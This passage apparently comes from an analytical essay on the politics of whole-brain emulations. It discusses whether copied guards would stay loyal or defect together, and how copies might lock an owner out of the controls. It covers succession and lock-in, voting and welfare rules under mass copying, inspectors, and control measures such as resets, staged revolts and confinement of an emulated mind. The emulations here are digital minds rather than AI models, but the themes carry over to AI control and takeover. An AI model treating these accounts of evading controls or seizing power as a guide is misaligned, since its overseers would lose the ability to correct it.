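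Copies would not be loyal in every case. An emulation made to work constantly for nothing might try to take back the original's life, which it would see as its own. Torturers could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and running one 10,000 times faster than everyone else could drive it mad. An owner who puts copies of himself on permanent night duty, at a speed that cuts them off from every other human, risks driving them to betray him or go mad.

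The author also concedes that an emulation would drift from the original over time, and that strong loyalty would probably decay into the weak kind or worse. A commenter objected that a copy running much faster than he did would soon want different things, because his own values had changed in ten years. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through ten years in less than four days.

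The author replied that people usually endorse how their values have changed, and that it's hard to imagine hating one's past self enough to let him die. The commenter thought this was mostly an illusion, since people judge their old values by their new ones. He said he might be horrified by the person he would become after hundreds of years. The emulations in the data centre would live through that much time in months.

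The reply gives much better reason to expect that copies wouldn't murder the owner than that they would obey him. A copy who feels protective of the owner might still lock him out of the controls for his own good and send him a generous allowance, leaving him safe but no longer in power.

Shulman's resets would stop the copies from drifting, but then the template has to be someone who accepts deletion. A man who wants to rule a million people for as long as possible may be one of the worst candidates available. Another commenter asked about people who want to be powerful themselves and wouldn't be satisfied if a copy had the power instead. The owner sounds like one of these people. If so, every copy of him wants to be the one in charge, and each has ten calendar minutes to arrange it before the next reset. (They might also dispute the title to the building. See *Competition among copies and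 among owners*.)

The owner might do better to copy someone who loves him and doesn't want to rule, such as a sister or an old friend, than to copy himself. Her copies wouldn't see themselves as the rightful owner, and they would have less to fight over. But their affection for him may depend on not knowing how he treats the people in his data centre, and as guards they would be bound to find out.

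### A hundred guards with the same fault

However carefully the owner chooses, he can't get the chance of defection down to zero, so it matters whether his guards would defect together. Suppose he has 100 of them and each has a 1% chance of defecting in a crisis. If they decide independently,

P(at least one defects) = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Suppose an owner has 100 guards, each with a 1% chance of defecting. If they decide independently, the chance that a majority defects is about 6 in 10^74. If they are copies who behave identically, either all of them stay loyal or all of them defect, and the chance that they all defect is 1%.

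| Defectors needed to bring him down | 100 independent guards | 100 identical guards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 1% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10 | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| 51 | practically zero | 1% |

Identical guards are much safer for the owner when a single defector could ruin him, for instance by giving the plotters the master password, but independent guards are much safer when the plotters need many defectors. With these numbers, independent guards become the better choice once the plotters need at least five.

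The owner can partly choose how many guards would have to turn against him for a betrayal to succeed. He could require a majority of them to approve any change to the power controls, and recruit them from unrelated lineages. For jobs in which one leak would be fatal, he could use copies of the person he has tested most thoroughly. Mixing lineages means he has to test each one separately, and guards who don't know how the others think may hesitate when he needs them to act together.

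Real guards' decisions would be partly correlated. A human bodyguard who sees his colleagues wavering is more likely to waver himself, and copies with different posts and friends will sometimes choose differently. Suppose that half of each guard's 1% risk of defecting comes from a fault they all share and the other half from private grievances. The chance of losing the majority is then about 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault. To protect himself from a mass defection, the owner should look for whatever his guards have in common, which is a lot if they are all copies of one person.

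The owner also faces more than one crisis. If a new one arose every calendar week, different enough from the others to be a fresh test, identical guards with a 1% chance of defecting each time would have a 41% chance of deserting him together within a year. The staged revolts could reveal some of the guards' weaknesses beforehand, but his workers have about a thousand years to find the others.

### When the owner dies

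Even perfect guards won't keep a mortal owner in power after his death. In extracts from his chapter that he put on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes hadn't lasted long and asked whether this was inherent or just luck. His answer, as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, was that foreign armies destroyed some of these regimes, while others softened when the leader died and somebody less committed, such as Khrushchev, took over.

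Caplan concluded that succession is the key to a totalitarian state's longevity. As long as such a state has freer neighbours, it must let its future leaders see something of the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but leaders who have seen it may stop believing in the system. He therefore thought the great dangers were technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and movement towards a world government. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither estimate is specifically about emulations.

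Copying seems to be the kind of technology Caplan had in mind. The owner can have himself scanned, appoint a saved state as his heir and start it when he dies. The heir will be no more corrupted by foreign ideas than the owner was when he was scanned. But the owner still faces a version of Caplan's dilemma, because an heir who has been in storage for a calendar year has missed a thousand years of his workers' history. If the heir learns enough to govern them, he may change his mind about how to do it.

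*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to keep a detailed record of almost any set of values intact, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions or even trillions of years. Error-correcting storage can protect the record from decay. If an institution is unsure what its founders would have wanted, it can run emulations of them and ask. If a mind's values drift, the institution can restore an earlier version of it. At the extreme, the institution could forbid any reasoning that might plausibly change its values, though this would halt philosophy. It would also need enough economic and military power to prevent outsiders from interfering.

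The argument is about whether copying could produce loyal enforcers, not whether anyone will do it. Error correction can keep a file unchanged for a very long time. Keeping the emulated person loyal is harder, because a perfectly preserved person can still be deceived. If a clever false argument persuades one copy that her founder would have wanted the doors open, it will probably persuade the others too.

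In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist asks how a regime could last forever when its subjects reproduce, and so would keep evolving and might get better at resisting. Guards who always start from the same saved state don't evolve, but the workers still change as long as competition keeps replacing them with copies of more capable templates.

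A ruler who never died would avoid the problem of succession, but it isn't clear how often death is what removes dictators from power. Sandberg used databases of political leaders to build a statistical model of how ageing affects the chance of losing power. He found that authoritarian leaders who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average. This fits Svolik's count, because a ruler who lived for ever would face the risk of a coup for an unlimited time. A participant in a discussion of the forum post *Against immortality* was only partly reassured, because he was worried about rare exceptions. If 2% of dictators could work out how to stay in power for a thousand years, the historical data probably wouldn't be rich enough to show it.

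The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and better methods of staying in power.

Death has mattered most in regimes that began with a revolution. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan says that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so prospects are bleak until the whole founding generation has died. He thinks China was amazingly lucky to get Deng Xiaoping after Mao. Torigian (2023) argues in *A Hard Act to Follow* that, contrary to the usual story, Deng and Khrushchev won more through personal prestige, manipulation and force than through the appeal of reform. Khrushchev was able to have his rival Beria arrested in 1953 because senior army officers were willing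 to do it.

An owner who stopped ageing and also copied perfectly loyal guards would remove the two most common internal threats to a dictator, natural death and betrayal by his guards. He would then have most to fear from outsiders. Doing both is harder than doing either alone, because the guards could pause an owner who had become an emulation.

If the owner stays human instead, the guards will outlive him. Each guard starts her shift from a state saved while he was alive, so somebody has to tell her that he is dead and whom to obey, and whoever writes that message can choose his successor.

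## Law, votes and the prospects of a more equal order

A law could name the owner's successor or forbid anyone to hold the owner's powers. The emulations in the data centre would need a government to keep enforcing that law, even though they could do very little to help or harm that government.

### People who can't rise up

In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a commenter who feared abuse of emulations on private servers predicted that governments wouldn't keep trying to prevent it. The commenter thinks modern democracies are stable largely because the people could overthrow the government if they had to. Emulations on a private server couldn't, so policy would gradually drift towards the interests of those who can influence it. The commenter expects the same to happen to humans if governments get armies of autonomous drones.

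The post's author replied that nobody can predict an emulated society in such detail. The author plans to be among the first emulations and to steer culture, regulation and technology towards something good and stable, or at least to choose the starting conditions carefully. The commenter answered that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that emulation allows bigger ones than ever, so people need a plan now. The author expected a huge amount of planning once the technology looked close.

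In response to someone else's worry about emulating ruthless people, one author wants to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that if a few turn out to be "evil sociopaths" the rest can band together and enforce norms, as people do today. This is a reasonable answer if the emulations have roughly equal power and the danger comes from a few of them. It doesn't deal with a bad owner of the hardware, who can switch the emulations off if they try to apply their norms to him, however many of them there are.

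The commenter's premise is too strong, though. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, although the people it freed could not vote. Revolts such as the one in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped to persuade Parliament, but so did decades of campaigning by people in Britain whom the revolts didn't threaten. Parliament paid the £20 million in compensation to the owners. As the post's author pointed out, though, countries with laws against cruelty to animals also have factory farms. Governments sometimes protect those who can't fight back, but less reliably when a profitable industry depends on leaving them unprotected.

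Emulations could at least argue their own case. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* predicted that within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support giving them basic protection from harm, and about a third would support giving them civil rights beyond that.

A third participant questioned the plan to shape things early, asking why the first emulations, once they had power, would emulate anybody else. The author couldn't guarantee that they would, but would try to bring in many like-minded people next rather than become a singleton. The participant also pointed out that a group chosen for skill in philosophy would have a much higher share of atheists than humanity does, and that many people would oppose it for that reason. Early choices may well shape institutions for a long time, so everyone left out of them has a reason to object.

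### When some citizens are far more capable

One writer on AI safety argues that human ethics and law work only among people of similar ability. Humans have never been reliably kind to strangers they have power over, and emulated humans would be no better. Societies cope because no criminal is vastly cleverer than the police, and even so, many crimes go unsolved. If some emulations could improve themselves until they were several times as intelligent as others, the writer thinks the cleverest would exploit everyone else, including most other emulations. The writer proposes a legal system run by a trustworthy AI at least twice as clever as the cleverest citizen. Without one, society would have to forbid emulations to speed up, copy or enhance themselves, or allow it only under close supervision.

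This is a serious objection to the idea that ordinary people could band together, but it depends on large improvements in intelligence, and Hanson expects emulated brains to allow only small changes. The million emulations in the data centre are fast and numerous, but not brilliant, so a police force of ordinary minds could keep up with them if it ran at the same speed.

Using AI judges also leaves open how to limit the hardware owner's power. An AI judge runs on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can stop the judge, slow it down or restore a version saved before a ruling they dislike.

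### What Hanson and Hughes disagreed about

In a 2004 book, the bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's 1994 essay on political grounds, calling its scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia." The two argued about it by email in 2006, and a journal published the exchange in 2007 as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

Hanson complained that Hughes had mistaken a forecast for a recommendation. Economists usually start with a case with little regulation and then ask what different rules would change. Hanson hadn't predicted a ruling elite, and he had suggested that politicians could tax emulations and compensate the people who lost out. Hughes still found it revealing that Hanson's essay treated taxes as a concession to angry voters. Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, a basic income, limits on copying and strong regulation to slow the transition. He also suggested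 labour laws, such as a 50-hour maximum working week and a rule that emulations must spend at least 30% of their processor time on themselves.

Hanson repeatedly asked who would pay whom if wealth were redistributed. People in his scenario can be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied often or seldom, which makes eight groups. Suppose a lineage has a million copies with $10 each, and one human has $100,000. The human is 10,000 times richer than any one copy but a hundred times poorer than the lineage as a whole. She may also need far more than an emulation does to stay alive, although Hanson thought this gave her a weaker claim if she could become an emulation and refused. If wealth is measured per individual, a tax on emulations for the benefit of humans would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

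Hughes answered that money should go from rich to poor, regardless of how many copies they had or what they ran on. He added that the lineage problem was serious and that he couldn't solve it. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people, because they would soon diverge, but he didn't think anyone should be confident about it.

Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about people who don't exist yet. Hanson thinks it is good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he thinks a rule that raises wages by preventing most emulations from existing does great harm. Hughes thinks that only existing people have rights, and that limiting copies is no stranger than any other limit on reproduction. Someone who accepts Hanson's view could prefer a billion poor emulations to a million comfortable ones, whatever the economic evidence.

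Hanson was right to ask for details, since a tax can't be collected without knowing who owes it. But the proposals they argued over mostly concern income. Whether someone else can delete an emulation depends on who controls her hardware, even if she has a generous basic income, and control of it would protect her even if she were poor.

### A million new voters

If emulations could vote, they might be able to take the owner's powers away peacefully. Copying makes this hard to arrange fairly.

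Suppose a country has 900,000 voters, and one of them makes a million copies of herself just before an election. She and her copies have 1,000,001 votes out of 1,900,000, or about 53%. If each copy runs on a machine that costs 60 cents an hour, and voting takes an hour, the copies cost her $600,000.

A waiting period wouldn't necessarily stop her. Suppose each copy has to live through 18 years before voting, as humans generally do. At 1,000 times human speed, that takes less than a week and costs about $95 a copy, which the copies can cover themselves if they find jobs that pay a subsistence wage. The rule does some good, though, because after 18 years of separate lives some of the copies may vote against her.

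The owner of the data centre is best placed to make a million voters, because he already has the machines and can pick a template that agrees with him. He can also defeat the secret ballot by running a copy of each emulated voter through a mock polling booth the night before an election and pausing anyone whose vote he doesn't like. This would be harder if the emulations ran under encryption that kept him from reading their minds.

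In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The main options would affect the 900,000 voters and the woman with a million copies as follows.

| Rule | Her lineage's share | Main weakness |
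|---|---|---|
| One vote for each person | 53% | Anyone with enough hardware can buy an election |
| One vote for each lineage | 1 vote in 900,000 | Each copy has about a millionth of a vote |
| Two chambers, one elected by persons and one by lineages | A majority in the first, almost nothing in the second | Each chamber can block the other |
| At most ten copies for each person | 11 votes in about 900,000 | Somebody has to find hidden copies |

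Giving each lineage one vote removes the incentive to make copies for extra votes, but it could leave the data centre's workers with almost no say. If a million workers were copied from 30 templates, they would have 30 votes between them, and a small human village could outvote them on whether the owner may delete them.

Hughes suggested two legislative chambers, modelled on the American Senate and House of Representatives, to protect humans and emulations from each other's new laws. But if the owner of the hardware is already in power, he can stay there as long as the chambers disagree, because they can't then pass a law to remove him. He can rely on them to disagree if humans control one chamber and emulations the other.

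Limits on copying would make the other rules work better, since one vote for each person is fair enough when nobody can have more than ten copies. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that illegally made copies might be given less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them. But this would punish the copies, who didn't choose to exist.

### Equal shares that don't stay equal

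Wealth raises a similar problem. If two people start with $1 million each and one splits her estate among ten copies, each copy has $100,000. To make all eleven people equal, a government would have to leave each with about $182,000, which means taking more than $800,000 from the person who made no copies. If it does nothing, the copies stay poorer because of a decision someone else made before they existed.

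A basic income would reward copying even more directly. Suppose a country pays each of its million residents $20 a day, and a machine costs $14.40 a day to run. At first, each new copy earns its lineage a profit of $5.60 a day. If the country can't raise more than $20 million a day, copying stays profitable until the population reaches about 1.39 million. By then the payment has fallen to $14.40, and everybody lives at subsistence on public money.

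Human populations can also grow faster than public funds, but only over generations. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a universal safety net for digital minds would require rules on reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run. A government could instead pay each lineage a fixed sum, but a copy whose relatives had already spent it would get nothing.

### Minimum wages and hidden workers

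A minimum wage doesn't require taxes, but Hanson thinks it could lead to slavery. His post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman's explanation of Russian serfdom. Enslaving a man is worthwhile only if his free wage would be well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. Serfdom had withered in crowded medieval Europe because wages were near subsistence. When Russia expanded into the steppe, land became plentiful and workers scarce, so landowners tied peasants to the land to avoid bidding up wages.

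Hanson argues that if an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, some people will copy emulations against their will onto secret computers and torture them into working. Finding these computers might require continually inspecting every object that could contain one. He thinks letting wages fall to near subsistence would be a more robust protection against slavery, because there would be little to gain from it.

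In the debate with Hughes, Hanson gave a version without torture. An emulation named John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Running an emulation costs $1 a year, but the legal wage is $100, so he would have to pay $1 million a year. If he secretly uses 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies share his interest in the business and presumably won't report him. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than about ten times their natural level before the temptation to cheat became unmanageable.

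An employer does gain more from cheating when the gap between cost and wage is wider, but scarce labour hasn't always led to slavery. The Black Death killed at least a third of England's people in 1348–49, and landowners got Parliament to cap wages in 1351. Wages still rose, and serfdom largely disappeared over the next century and a half. English landowners had similar reasons to Russian landowners for holding workers down, but less power to do it.

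One reader of Hanson's post doubted that low wages would prevent torture. The reader argued that if torture makes people work harder, emulations who agree to it will outcompete those who refuse, even at subsistence wages, and if it doesn't, a slave-owner has no use for it either. Another reader thought that an emulation whose host will delete her for not working is already a slave. Hanson separates ownership of a worker's pain, actions and income in *The Future of Slavery*, so he could reply that she still controls more of her life than a slave does, though she doesn't control much if she can refuse a job only by dying.

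A minimum wage might still be worthwhile if inspectors could catch most of the cheats. Hughes compared enforcing it to enforcing traffic law. He sped to work every day and had received two tickets in ten years, but he thought cheap automatic detection would let voters choose how strictly to enforce the law. Hanson replied that one country without a minimum wage would undermine it everywhere, so the rule would need global government, and Hughes agreed.

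### Inspectors inside the machines

Almost every protection discussed so far requires somebody to look inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds. They want something like the services that protect children from abuse at home, and suggest a digital inspector that sees everything on a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place and discards its memory of the visit. Like the teams Shulman proposed for checking treaties, it could run on published code that both sides had examined.

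They also don't think the law can rely on consent. An unusually compliant person could agree to terrible conditions and then copy herself until her copies formed an enormous exploited underclass, if employers wanted workers like her. This challenges Hanson's reply that every copy remembers agreeing to the bargain. Someone can easily find a template who will say yes, so an inspector can learn very little from her agreement about whether the bargain is decent.

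Inspection could protect emulations from the owner, but governments will also want to protect humans from emulations, and may do so with the same methods the owner uses to stay in power. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma. A company builds her in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any particular person. The company adjusts her over the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity until she can think coherently. Safety rules then require it to test her in a secure virtual environment. The company confines her, watches her and modifies her goals.

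Bradley and Saad argue that making a mind like Emma's safe for humans is likely to wrong her in many ways, such as by systematically deceiving her, making her suffer or destroying her. They want people to solve these problems before creating such minds, though they don't claim that a humane method is impossible. In their story, the public mostly ignores the possibility that Emma is conscious, and employees who object tend to leave the company quietly. Bradley and Saad also expect that whoever developed an emulation could profit by copying her widely as cheap labour, so early habits could spread to very many people.

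If safety law required the owner of a data centre to read emulations' messages, stage false opportunities to revolt and reset anyone who took them, the law would also protect the owner's power. It could limit this effect by giving these powers to a separate agency and letting an emulation appeal to a court that runs at her speed.

### Putting the state in charge of the hardware

A government could take over the data centre and run it for everyone's benefit. It could charge rent at cost, guarantee each emulation a place and stop competing owners from lowering standards to save money. Competitors could not bankrupt it in a price war, so it could afford to treat its tenants well.

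But the commenter's worry about private servers applies to public ones as well, because the state would then have all of the owner's powers. A minister who feared losing an election could slow the opposition's voters to human speed the day before, so that they experienced one day of campaigning while everyone else experienced almost three years. Or he could restore the entire electorate from copies saved before a scandal. No elected politician has ever had such power over voters, and these voters couldn't storm the ministry, because they run on its computers.

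A constitution could divide the controls among several bodies that answer to different people. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups jointly supervise automated armies and police to prevent coups, and the same idea would suit the power switch of a public data centre. If five independent agencies each held a key and any three could stop an emulation, a minister would have to win over three agencies instead of one technician. This protection would fail if all five agencies rented the computers their staff run on from the same ministry.

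How well public ownership would work for emulations therefore depends on how well the government is restrained. A restrained government could treat them much better than a private owner in a price war would, but if the restraints failed, every emulation in the country would be under one ruler and have nowhere else to go.

### Many owners and a right to leave

The opposite policy is to spread the hardware among many owners and give every emulation the right to move. If 1,000 owners have 1,000 tenants each, a cruel owner can harm his own thousand tenants, but he can do little to them once they leave.

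An emulation who wanted to move to another host would need more than ownership of a copy of her file. Her current host would have to hand over her complete, current state when she asked, quickly enough by her clock, and delete every copy he kept. The new host would need a machine available to run her. Inspectors would have to check the deletion, because otherwise the old host could secretly keep running a copy of her.

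An emulation who wants to leave her host also needs another host willing to take her. Competition won't provide one for an emulation whose trade has just become obsolete, and she is the one most likely to need to leave. The law could provide for a small public data centre that has to accept anyone, running them at human speed if necessary to keep the cost down. The state would then own a refuge rather than the hardware everyone runs on, although the people in it would still depend on the state.

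Dispersed ownership tends to become concentrated as thrifty owners overtake spendthrift ones. A government could give every emulation her own machine and forbid her to sell it or borrow against it, much as some American states stop most creditors from taking a debtor's home. She would also need enough income to replace the machine when it wore out. The government could also cap the share of all hardware that any one owner may control. This should be easier to enforce than a limit on copies, because a secret emulation can be hidden among other files, while a data centre that uses 60 megawatts needs a big electricity connection and many chips.

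With these measures, some people would still be richer or faster than others, but it would be harder for one person to stop everybody else, which matters more for preventing domination.

### Whether an equal order would last

An equal society is stable only if it becomes equal again after a disturbance. Suppose one of the 1,000 owners seizes ten of his neighbours' data centres. The other 989 have good reason to stop him and still control nearly all the hardware, so they probably will. If he has taken 600 before they act, they probably can't. When ownership is dispersed, the owners can therefore reverse small seizures of power but not large ones, and they have to act quickly. A court that takes a calendar month to rule may do so only after the seizure is complete.

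An unequal order recovers more easily than an equal one, because it can survive a change of ruler. Someone who overthrows an equal order gains all the owner's powers, and equality returns only if he gives them up or others take them from him and share them out.

Both kinds of society would face a very large number of shocks. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and confiscations continue at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a normal human lifespan would include far too many to survive. If a society has one major upheaval per subjective century and runs at 1,000 times human speed, it would have one about every five weeks, or about 300 in thirty calendar years. An equal order with a 99% chance of surviving each upheaval would have about a 5% chance of surviving them all. For a 50% chance of surviving them all, the risk from each would have to be about 0.23%.

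Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires extremely stable institutions. They suggest that exact copies of minds committed to a constitution could enforce it, including its protection of minorities, but they say the same method could enforce tyranny. An equal order would have the same problem with its enforcers as the owner has with his guards, because copies who share a fault may all fail in the same crisis. Unlike the owner, it could take its enforcers from many lineages and place them with many owners, since sharing power among them would not threaten it.

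They also advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them. It would be difficult to follow this advice and also protect equality for thirty thousand experienced years. If the founders let later voters change the rules easily, someone may eventually make enough copies to vote to abolish equality. If they make the rules unchangeable and count votes by lineage, a worker in the data centre could still have only a millionth of a vote long after everyone has forgotten the reason for the rule.
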